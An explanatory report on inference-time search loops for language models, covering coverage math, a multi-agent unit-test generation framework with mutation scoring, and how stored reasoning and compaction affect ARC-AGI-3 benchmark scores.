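# Inference-time multi-agent search with persistent state: what it adds to language-model reasoning and what it costs

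## Frozen weights, search and persistent state

A program can ask a language model a hard question once and take the answer, or it can call the same model many times, test the answers, store the results and try again. The question is when this loop gives better reasoning than one long attempt or many independent ones, and which part of it increases the compute required. The model's weights don't change, so any gain must come from the search and the stored results.

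### What stays fixed

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It takes text split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and returns a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeating it gives the same answer. Methods that rely on repeated attempts therefore need the randomness of sampling, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) points out.

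Tokens are also the usual unit of compute and price, and providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues price GLM-5, one of five low-cost models they tested, at $1.00 per million tokens read and $3.20 per million written. When a loop feeds its old notes back to the model, the user pays for those tokens again each time.

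Post-training means any change to the weights after the initial training on text. It may be fine-tuning on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A method is training-free if it leaves the weights unchanged during the task. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and ran it on pre-trained models without fine-tuning. The five models of Yang and colleagues are reasoning models, a kind that developers now routinely train with reinforcement learning. A loop built on such a model is still training-free, but its score includes any gains from the earlier training. That training can also change the range of answers available to search. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*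 (2026), post-training can raise the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt while lowering the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

### Three ways to spend more compute

The simplest way to use more computation at inference is to let one attempt run longer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt lead a sufficiently large model to write out its own intermediate steps, which improves its results in arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. Current reasoning models do this without examples, and whoever runs the model can adjust how long it reasons. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude but workable way to extend the reasoning by blocking the token that ends the thinking phase and appending the word "Wait", after which the model continues.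 The attempt can only run as long as the context length allows, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

One can instead sample many attempts independently and combine them at the end. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and returned the most common final answer. This raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. No attempt uses another's output, so all the calls can run at the same time.

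The remaining option is a loop, in which later calls read the results of earlier ones. Three designs from 2023 set the pattern:

- Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, which helped a good deal with dialogue and code but moved GPT-4 only from 92.9% to 93.1% in mathematics.
- Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model write down a lesson after each failed trial and kept the latest lessons, usually one to three, in the prompt for the next trial.
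- Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the model propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue only from the most promising.

For this report, the useful distinction is between what happens inside a model call and what a program stores between calls. Labels in the literature group methods differently. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods into parallel, sequential, hybrid and internal ones, while *Continually self-improving AI* classifies a single long reasoning trace as "sequential" because its later steps depend on its earlier ones. That is accurate, but it puts one long call in the same category as a loop of sixty calls.

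### A loop as three functions

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, give a general form that makes this line exact. Take a question X and a model M. The state S(t) is a list of N complete responses from the model, and three functions act on it:

- a start function makes the first state, S(1), from X;
- a transition function makes S(t+1) from S(t), with X and M also available to it;
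- an output function reads an answer Y(t) off the state S(t).

Most published methods differ only in how they fill these slots.

| Method | Start | Transition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | one answer | none | that answer |
| Majority vote | N independent answers | none | the most common answer |
| Self-refinement | one answer | criticise the current answer, then revise it | the current answer |
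| Reasoning cache | one answer and an empty summary | summarise the state, then answer again from the summary | the current answer |
| Recursive self-aggregation | N independent answers | write N new answers, each from K old ones picked at random | one answer picked at random |

The last row is the method that Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) present in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. They note that it reduces to self-refinement when K = 1. The reasoning cache is an example of compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the loop can continue.

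A method is stateless if it has no transition function, so every attempt depends only on the question. It is stateful if at least one transition puts something from an earlier call into a later prompt. By this definition, a single attempt of 100,000 tokens is stateless, even though its later tokens depend on its earlier ones. Rance and colleagues likewise count a long chain of thought as one model call.

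Under this definition, the next state depends only on the present state, the question and the model, so anything the program leaves out of the state is lost. Versions of self-refinement differ in what they keep. In the version of Rance and colleagues, the state is only the latest answer, and the program discards each critique after using it once, so the state stays roughly the same size. The original algorithm of Madaan and colleagues puts every earlier answer and critique into the prompt so that the model has its past mistakes in context, and its state therefore grows every round.

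Rance and colleagues consider only loops that run entirely in natural language. They exclude problem-specific tools, verifiers tuned to the task, subagents and weight updates. But their three functions can also describe loops with tools, if the transition can run a program and the state can hold the program's output.

A round is one pass through the loop (propose, test or criticise, update the state). The persistent state is whatever the loop stores and feeds back into later rounds, such as transcripts, notes, scores, candidate answers or shared files. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools, stores the state and decides when to stop. Within a round, the actor proposes candidate answers and the critic scores or comments on them. An adversary changes the problem or attacks a candidate to expose its weaknesses. A verifier is anything that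 judges whether a candidate is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a scorer or another model call. The terms "actor" and "critic" come from reinforcement learning, where training usually updates both. Here their weights stay fixed, and they are often the same model with different prompts.

### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

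1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this comes to about 63%. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems in a set with at least one correct answer in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers draw n ≥ k answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p makes its forecasts far too optimistic. Iyengar (2026) gives an example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage at ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because ten attempts are too few for the 44 problems the model almost never solves, and extra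 attempts on the easy ones are wasted. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that as k grows without limit, coverage approaches the share of problems with p above zero. It also warns against treating failure at a finite k as proof that p is zero.

This gives a loop something definite to beat. In a loop the chance of success can change from round to round. Write p(t) for the chance that round t produces a correct answer when all earlier rounds have failed. Coverage after T rounds is then

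1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(T)),

and independent sampling is the special case in which every p(t) equals p. Suppose that p is 0.01 at the start and that reading the first failure lifts it to 0.05 for all later rounds. Twenty rounds now reach the 63% that took a hundred independent samples. Suppose instead that after four rounds the loop falls into an attractor, a set of answers it is unlikely to leave, and that all of them are wrong. Coverage then sticks near 4%, and the hundred independent samples win easily. Whether persistent state helps with finding answers comes down to which way it moves p(t).

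### From coverage to a submitted answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct, but a user wants one answer. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it when one exists. More sampling reliably raises only the first probability.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports a large gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sampled answer, and the accuracy of the answers selected. The study drew 10,000 answers per problem from the same Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage on the mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while selection by majority vote or by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting gains little because a correct answer that appears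 once in a thousand samples doesn't change which answer is most common.

Even a fairly good verifier limits how accurate the system can be. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the system submits a random accepted candidate. If p, the probability that a candidate is correct, is 0.01, then out of 10,000 candidates the verifier accepts about 100 correct ones and about 495 wrong ones, so the submitted answer is right about 17% of the time. By Iyengar's formula for this kind of selection, more samples would not raise that figure; only a lower rate of false acceptances or a higher p would.

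Newer models have the same problem. Yang and colleagues had GLM-5 write three programs for each of 100 competition tasks and then choose one. At least one program was correct for 88 tasks, but the system submitted a correct one for only 55, fewer than the 66 that GLM-5 solved in a single attempt. In most of the lost cases, GLM-5 returned no usable choice. When the harness instead chose from the same candidates by keeping the program that passed the most public examples in the task description, it submitted a correct one for 87 tasks. The fault was almost entirely in selection, and running the programs on those examples fixed it without another model call.

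### The baselines

Any claim for a loop needs something simpler to stand against, and three baselines recur.

A single greedy pass uses the least compute. The equivalent for reasoning models is one full attempt, which can be long. Yang and colleagues allow up to 131,072 tokens per attempt in mathematics and programming.

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common of k independent answers. The winning answer needs only a plurality, not a majority, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) explains, and voting over two valid answers has no systematic advantage over taking one. The method requires final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. With many samples, it returns the answer the model gives most often, so it helps on problems where that answer is correct and hurts on the rest.

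Best-of-k takes the best result among k independent attempts, but the literature uses the term in two senses. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) uses it for the candidate with the highest verifier score, which a deployed system can select. Yao and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. This measures coverage, which is useful in practice only where a verifier can identify a correct attempt.

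"Tree of Thoughts" compares several ways of using GPT-4 to play the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers once each and equals 24. On 100 fairly hard games, a single chain of thought succeeded 4% of the time on average, and a majority vote over 100 chains succeeded 9% of the time. At least one of 100 chains was correct in 49% of games. A refinement loop of up to ten rounds solved 27%, even with feedback whenever the equation was wrong. Tree search, which kept the five most promising partial solutions at each step, solved 74%.

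With the same weights and the same game, one stateful method did worse than independent sampling and another did better, but the budgets were not equal. A compute-matched comparison gives both sides the same amount of one named resource, such as tokens, calls or money. Yao and colleagues equated one visited node of the tree with one complete sample, although a node holds a single line of arithmetic and the model also rated each candidate line three times.

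## A complete loop, step by step: generating unit tests

Writing unit tests suits a search loop because a program can run each attempt and measure the result. Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built such a loop in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search*. It has an actor, an adversary, a critic, an executor that runs code, and a controller that keeps the state and decides when to stop. They report that the loop achieves higher line coverage on real software than ordinary prompts do. They credit the gain to combining persistent state with evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates from each round for the next.

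### Code coverage and mutants

A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code, usually a single function, and checks the result. An edge case is an input near the limits of what the function should handle, such as zero, an empty list or a value exactly on a threshold. Take an invented function that gives a discount on orders above 100:

```python
def price(total, rate):
    if total > 100:
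        return total * (1 - rate)
    return total
```

A test might call `price(200, 0.1)` and check that the answer is 180. An order of exactly 100 is an edge case.

Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. Line coverage counts lines, function coverage counts functions, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, here "above 100" and "not above 100". Code coverage is different from the coverage of problems in the previous section.

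High code coverage doesn't guarantee good tests. The calls `price(200, 0)` and `price(50, 0)` execute every line and both branches, but both branches return the total when the rate is zero, so a mistake in the discount wouldn't show. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024), a benchmark of test writing for real Python projects, warns that a model can reach 100% coverage by calling every function and checking nothing.

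Mutation testing is a stricter measure. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool makes slightly changed copies of the program, called mutants, and the tests then run on the original and every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the tool makes three mutants of `price`. The first changes `>` to `<`, the second changes `>` to `>=`, and the third changes the minus sign to a plus. The two calls with a rate of zero kill none of them. Adding `price(200, 0.1)` kills the first and the third, for a score of 2/3. Only an order of exactly 100 with a nonzero rate kills the second. At a rate of 0.1, the original returns 100 and the mutant returns 90. Code coverage is 100% throughout. The mutation score is stricter than coverage but takes more computation,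 since every mutant requires another run of the tests.

### The first round and the stored state

The system takes one source file, f. It first searches for edge cases, and then a single model call turns them into a file of unit tests. Lalan and colleagues assume that writing valid test code is easy once the inputs are good, so they search only over the inputs.

The first round makes no model call. A hand-written set of rules proposes values that often cause trouble in Python:

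- numbers such as 0, 1, −1, 2^31 − 1, infinity and "not a number";
- strings that are empty, very long, full of emoji or shaped like an injection attack;
- lists that are empty, very long or deeply nested;
- dictionaries with empty values or reserved names as keys;
- values known to raise errors, such as a zero divisor.

After n − 1 rounds, the controller holds the state

S(n−1) = (ζ, μ, κ, c, R),

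where each symbol stands for a history running from round 1 to round n − 1. The edge cases are ζ, the mutation scores μ, the code coverage scores κ, the exception signals c (a record of errors the inputs triggered) and the rewards R. The paper describes this state as non-Markovian, meaning that the next proposal depends on more than the latest round. Because the history sits inside the state, the loop still fits the three functions introduced earlier. The rules are the start function, one full round is the transition, and the call that writes the test file is the output function.

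### A later round

From the second round on, the actor is a language model. Its prompt contains the source code, the functions with their parameters, a summary of feedback from the last run, the earlier edge cases and the number of new cases to generate. Its instructions are to return new and distinct cases, spread evenly over the functions, as structured data with no other text. Each case is a set of arguments with no expected result.

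The executor runs the cases on f inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with limits on memory and time. It records outputs, errors and code coverage. It accepts only single source files and doesn't index the rest of the repository, so it works poorly on code that depends on other files.

Next comes the adversary. It makes about 30 mutants of f per round, and the harness runs the edge cases on a random sample of them. A case kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from that of f. With K mutants killed and S surviving, the round's mutation score is

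μ = K / (K + S).

This step uses Cosmic Ray, an existing mutation tool, and the critic is a formula. Only the actor calls a language model during the search, although the paper describes a system of several agents. The adversary mutates f in every round without regard to which earlier mutants survived, so it doesn't adapt to the actor.

### The reward

The critic combines the measurements into one number:

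R = [α·c + β·(κ + max(0, 0.5·(κ − θ)))] × γ·μ.

The first term in the bracket gives credit for triggering errors, and the second for code coverage, with a bonus for coverage above a threshold θ. The mutation score multiplies the whole bracket, and α, β, γ and θ are adjustable settings. The critic then rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range.

As an example with invented numbers, let α = 0.2, β = 0.8, γ = 1 and θ = 0.5, and suppose a set of edge cases triggers an error (c = 1), covers 70% of the code and kills 60% of the mutants. The coverage bonus is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the bracketed term is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 and the reward is 0.84 × 0.6 = 0.504. With these settings the reward can range from 0 to 1.2, so the rescaled reward is 0.504 / 1.2 = 0.42. The table compares this set with a shallower one.

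| Invented example | Thorough set | Shallow set |
|---|---|---|
| Exception signal c | 1 | 1 |
| Code coverage κ | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Mutation score μ | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Bracket | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Reward before rescaling | 0.504 | 0.114 |
| Rescaled reward | 0.42 | 0.095 |

The shallow set scores higher on the bracket alone, but multiplying by μ leaves it with less than a quarter of the thorough set's reward. Multiplying by μ also means that further coverage adds little until the mutation score rises. Above the threshold, ten more percentage points of code coverage add 0.1 × 1.5 × β × γ × μ to the reward before rescaling, which is 0.072 for the thorough set and 0.012 for the shallow one.

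The same multiplication can discard useful progress. If a new input reaches code that no earlier input reached but kills none of the sampled mutants, its reward is zero. The setting γ has no effect because it scales every reward equally, including the minimum and maximum, so the rescaling cancels it.

Sampling the mutants also adds noise. Suppose a set of edge cases would kill 18 of 30 mutants, but the harness tests it on only 10 of those 30, chosen at random. The measured score then has a standard deviation of about 0.13 around its true value of 0.6. Two rounds of equal quality can therefore get clearly different rewards, and the controller uses those rewards to decide what to keep and when to stop.

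### The archive, the stopping rules and the final file

After scoring, the controller keeps the K edge cases with the highest rewards, where K is a setting and not the count of killed mutants. Lalan and colleagues describe the archive as a population of diverse elites, but the algorithm ranks cases only by reward, not diversity. Code coverage depends on the whole set of cases, and two high-scoring cases that execute the same lines can push out a lower-scoring case that is the only one to reach a rare branch. The actor is also told not to repeat earlier cases, but it can reliably avoid repeating only those still in its prompt.

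The loop stops when either of two conditions holds:

- the sum of all rewards so far is at least τ;
- over the last p rounds, the highest and lowest rewards differ by at most δ.

The search can meet the first condition without finding a good set, although the paper says this condition indicates sufficient quality. Rewards are never negative after rescaling, so even low ones can add up to τ. With τ = 1, a loop with a reward of 0.42 every round stops after three rounds, and one with a reward of 0.095 would meet the condition after eleven. The number of rounds needed is roughly τ divided by the average reward, so files where the search does badly get more rounds. Comparing the best reward so far with τ would test quality directly.

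The second condition ends the search when the score plateaus for three rounds, whether near 0.1 or near 0.9. A run that has "converged" may therefore be stuck at a low score.

At the end, the model receives f and the stored cases and writes the test file. It is instructed to turn a case with an expected result into a check on the output, and a case with only inputs into a bare call to the function. The actor's cases have only inputs. A bare call fails the test only if the code raises an error, so a mutant that the search killed by comparing outputs may survive the finished tests. In the paper's example, from the web framework Django, one test checks only the type of the returned object. The results include no mutation scores for the finished files, so the size of this loss is unknown.

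The loop also does not check f for existing bugs, because it treats the current behaviour of f as correct. Jain and colleagues warn that generated tests can record a bug as the expected behaviour. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that when a check fails, the fault may lie in the test, the program, the environment or the reading of the requirement.

### Results on short problems and real files

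Lalan and colleagues compared the loop with six prompts, which contained zero, one or three examples, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They measured the edge cases produced with Llama-70B on the first benchmark, HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

| HumanEval, edge cases | Line | Branch | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 90.01% | 89.76% | 91.51% |
| No example | 82.77% | 81.92% | 85.36% |
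| No example, step by step | 86.90% | 86.73% | 87.5% |
| One example | 90.85% | 90.70% | 92.07% |
| One example, step by step | 87.21% | 87.04% | 88.41% |
| Three examples | 89.94% | 89.87% | 90.09% |
| Three examples, step by step | 88.18% | 88.13% | 89.33% |

A prompt with one example did slightly better than the loop on all three measures. For about 62% of problems, the loop stopped after the first round and never called the model to find edge cases. The hand-written rules produced the results for those problems without using the stored state.

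The harder benchmark, TestGenEvalMini, has 48 files from six real projects. Lalan and colleagues selected them from the 160-file Lite version of TestGenEval and left out modules that the executor couldn't handle reliably. The remaining files are shorter, with a median of 425 lines against 584. The next table gives the code coverage of the finished test files.

| TestGenEvalMini, test files | Line | Branch | Function |
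|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, Llama-70B | 29.80% | 16.55% | 29.24% |
| Loop, o4-mini | 28.22% | 15.28% | 27.78% |
| Loop, Gemma-2-27B | 26.95% | 14.88% | 28.05% |
| No example | 22.59% | 15.45% | 24.62% |
| No example, step by step | 22.31% | 16.02% | 22.83% |
| One example | 25.22% | 14.95% | 26.58% |
| One example, step by step | 25.24% | 15.22% | 27.28% |
| Three examples | 25.35% | 17.40% | 26.83% |
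| Three examples, step by step | 24.66% | 16.21% | 25.80% |

With every model, the loop had higher line and function coverage than any of the prompts. It beat the best prompt on line coverage by 4.45 points with Llama and 1.60 with Gemma. But on branch coverage, the three-example prompt beat all three versions of the loop, and the Gemma version scored below all six prompts. The paper doesn't report which model produced the prompt results for this table, so part of each gap may be a difference between models.

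Lalan and colleagues also measured the coverage of the edge cases on these files before the final call turned them into tests, this time comparing the loop with prompts to the same model. With Llama, the loop led on line, branch and function coverage. With o4-mini and Gemma, it led on line and function coverage but trailed on branch coverage. Llama's advantage in branch coverage therefore appears in the edge cases but not in the finished files. Lalan and colleagues suggest that the search favours inputs that raise errors, which can test one path through the code thoroughly and leave the alternative path untested. This fits the loop's reward, which includes a separate bonus for errors.

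### Did the stored state produce the gain?

The loop differs from the prompts in at least five ways. It starts from hand-written rules, makes more model calls on hard files, runs its candidates, selects among them by reward and carries state between rounds. Lalan and colleagues report no ablation (a run with one part removed), so the 4.45 points could come from any of these differences or from several together.

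More attempts alone can produce a gain of this size. Jain and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate twenty independent test files per program on the full TestGenEval benchmark. Code coverage rose from 14.1% with one file to 23.3% with twenty. The 8B model is much weaker than the 70B version, so the result doesn't apply directly to the larger model. But the increase is about twice the gap that Lalan and colleagues attribute to their framework, and they didn't give their prompts a comparable budget.

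The baseline prompts may also be weak. With a single direct request, Jain and colleagues measured line coverage of 30.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.4% for Gemma 27B on the 160-file Lite set. Both figures are higher than the 25.35% of the best prompt on TestGenEvalMini, even though the Mini files are shorter, and the Llama figure slightly exceeds the loop's 29.80%. The two sets contain different files, so the results aren't directly comparable. The prompt format is one possible cause of the difference. Jain and colleagues asked for a test file directly and showed the model how to import the code, while the prompts in the later paper first ask for edge cases as data and convert them in a second call. Running the direct prompt on the same 48 files would show whether the two-step format lowers the baselines' coverage.

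With only 48 files, the 4.45-point gap may also be partly due to chance. Lalan and colleagues report representative runs without error bars, although they describe the pattern as stable. In *TestForge*, Jain and Le Goues (2025) tested another loop, in which GPT-4o repeatedly edits a test file after reading error messages and coverage reports. On 45 programs from TestGenEval, line coverage was 60.0% against 54.0% for a single prompt, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Relying on the 4.45-point gap would therefore require repeated runs and a paired test across files.

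Across all 1,210 programs, TestForge's gains were significant, with line coverage rising from 34.8% to 44.4% and the mutation score from 18.4% to 33.8%. The comparison is still between up to 25 steps and one call, so it shows that the whole loop helps, but not that it beats independent attempts using the same amount of compute. The mutation score grew proportionally far more than coverage, so a study that reports only coverage, like the one by Lalan and colleagues, may miss much of what a loop adds.

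### Experiments that would separate the parts

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a discovery loop as two functions. One turns the history of experiments into a context for the model, and the other turns that context into the next proposal. This division suggests a way to test stored state by changing only the first function and keeping the model, the evaluator and the budget fixed. The paper measures the budget in money, partly because the number of calls can vary between rounds.

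For the unit-test loop, the following variants would isolate the parts. All those that call the model repeatedly should cost the same.

| Variant | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Rules only, then the test file | what the model adds to the search |
| Repeated actor calls given only the source code, with the results pooled and ranked by the same reward | the stored state |
| Full loop with earlier edge cases in the prompt but no scores | feedback, beyond a list of past attempts |
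| Full loop with μ set to 1 in the reward | the effect of the adversary on selection |
| Full loop with a description of each surviving mutant | what is lost by storing only a score |
| Several direct requests for a test file, with the tests merged | the two-step format |

The second variant matters most for the claim about persistent state, because it removes only the information passed between rounds and keeps the rules, execution and selection. Each variant needs several runs, and the finished test files should be evaluated on mutants that the search never used.

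Researchers have run parts of this programme with other test-writing systems. Chang and colleagues built a loop in which one language model writes tests and another writes mutants aimed at the weak points of those tests. On a sample of 50 real Java bugs, the full system found 27. It found 20 when the test writer was told that mutants had survived but not what they were, and 17 when the test writer received coverage reports instead. Lalan and colleagues' system stores mutation scores but not the mutants themselves, so its state is close to the version that found 20. *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 172 tasks, where removing feedback from artificial bugs lowered the detection rate for real bugs by 19.76 percentage points.

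Replacing the second model with MAJOR, a rule-based mutation tool, reduced the number of bugs found in the Java experiment from 27 to 23. A difference of four bugs is too small to settle whether the adversary has to be a language model. Without the loop, the system found only 13 bugs, but it also made far fewer model calls.

The most direct evidence on stored state comes from *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026). In its system, a model writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, then repairs the test after seeing it run. With a Claude Sonnet model, the system succeeded on 85 issues when it stopped after the first round of feedback, 88 with further rounds but no record of earlier changes, and 100 with further rounds and the record. With GPT-5.2, the counts were 84, 90 and 99. Most of the benefit of extra rounds depended on the record, although it also lengthens each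 prompt.

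## What the loop carries from one round to the next

A loop can store more than a record of earlier changes like the one in the Java experiment. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two decisions that every harness makes: what to save and what to load into the next prompt. The stored material can exceed ten million tokens, while the limit for a single call is between a hundred thousand and a million. A loop can therefore fail because it never saved a fact, or because it saved the fact but didn't load it into the next prompt.

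### A benchmark that depends on memory

Most of the direct evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each board is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to discover both by acting. There are 25 public games with six to ten levels each, and a semi-private set for official scores.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, the level score is

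S = min((h / a)², 1.15).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes only the first three levels at the baseline pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 29%.

The score therefore falls when an agent gets stuck and also when it wastes actions, for example by repeating an experiment whose result it has lost. An agent that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each one would score only about 63%.

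### What each kind of state keeps and loses

The table lists the main kinds of stored state. A harness can combine several of them.

| Stored state | What the harness saves | What it drops | What the next call reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | every message, action and result | nothing, until the prompt is full | everything saved |
| Retained reasoning | the private text the model writes before each answer | nothing, until the prompt is full | earlier reasoning, along with the conversation |
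| Self-written notes | whatever the model chose to record | the rest of the history | the notes |
| Compacted summary | a short account of older messages | the older messages | the summary and the latest messages |
| Scored archive | the best candidates and their scores | weaker candidates | a few of the best |
| Lessons across tasks | rules or skills from finished tasks | the history of those tasks | lessons chosen for the new task |
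| Searchable log | every action and result | nothing | the parts the model looks up |

Keeping the full transcript works until it no longer fits in the prompt, which happens quickly in ARC-AGI-3. A board has 4,096 cells, and each takes about one token, so a 175,000-token limit leaves room for about 42 boards. A game can last hundreds of actions. Many harnesses then use rolling truncation, which deletes the oldest messages to make room for new ones, but in these games those messages contain the early experiments that revealed the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes managing this history as a central challenge. A model's answers can also get worse when the prompt is very long but still under the limit.

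Reasoning models write private reasoning before each answer, and a harness may delete it once the answer arrives. The next call then includes what the model did but not why. In OpenAI's interface, a harness can keep the reasoning by passing the ID of the previous response, but the text stays hidden from the harness. If it contains a mistaken assumption, the harness can't find or correct it, and the mistake may carry over into every later call.

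With self-written notes, the model selects what to keep. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game with short runs of actions. It records confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts in files that outlast any one context window. The list of ruled-out guesses should stop the agent from repeating failed ideas. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card, but Frieder credits the combination of many design choices rather than any one component.

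Notes can omit something that later matters, and they can be false. A false note may do more damage, because later calls have no reason to retest a rule marked as confirmed. Writing the rules as a program makes such errors easier to catch. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema in which the model writes code that predicts the next board, then checks the predictions against the recorded history. The check catches a false rule if the history contains a case that the rule predicts wrongly. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models. It ran each game with the first model, reran those that scored below 80 with the second, and kept the higher score, so the figure partly reflects second attempts.

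Compaction keeps some information from every part of the history, whereas truncation keeps only the most recent part. Compaction fails when the summary leaves out a detail that seemed unimportant at the time but turns out to matter later. The detail is usually lost permanently, because the next compaction works from the summary, not the original messages.

A scored archive, such as the top-ranked edge cases in the unit-test loop, keeps the highest-scoring candidates but no history of earlier rounds. Later calls may therefore repeat candidates that the loop has dropped, and a wrong score can keep a bad candidate in the prompt for many rounds.

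Cross-task lessons remain after the problem that produced them is finished. ReasoningBank, which Fox and colleagues cite, turns past experience into entries that a model can retrieve later. The danger is that the model will retrieve a lesson that was true of an earlier task but is false of the current one.

A searchable log saves everything but puts almost none of it in the prompt. The model has to look up what it needs, so this design fails when the model searches badly or doesn't search when it should.

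### GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

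OpenAI then ran the model in a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. The limit changed from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, which makes little difference for text that is mostly boards. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

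Output tokens fell, so the new harness did not do better by letting the model think longer. Total token use is unknown because OpenAI reports only output tokens, not input tokens.

OpenAI gives no separate score for either setting. It saw the model reason less before each action and follow more coherent strategies when reasoning was retained. It then found that compaction raised the score and reduced output tokens further. Two more runs, each with only one setting enabled, would show how much each contributes.

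Training may also explain part of the gain. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that keep the models' reasoning and summarise older messages. The official harness therefore ran GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions unlike those of its training, and the new harness restored the training conditions. A model trained to work from short notes might gain less from the same change.

Some coverage made the improvement look larger than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%. According to figures from Zeng and colleagues, 7.8% is the score for the semi-private games, and the matching score for the public games is 13.3%. The article also reports a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He considers it fair to use general settings that are open to every user, as long as testers report the settings and the cost,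 but not to use harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. He added that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue".

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

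| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |

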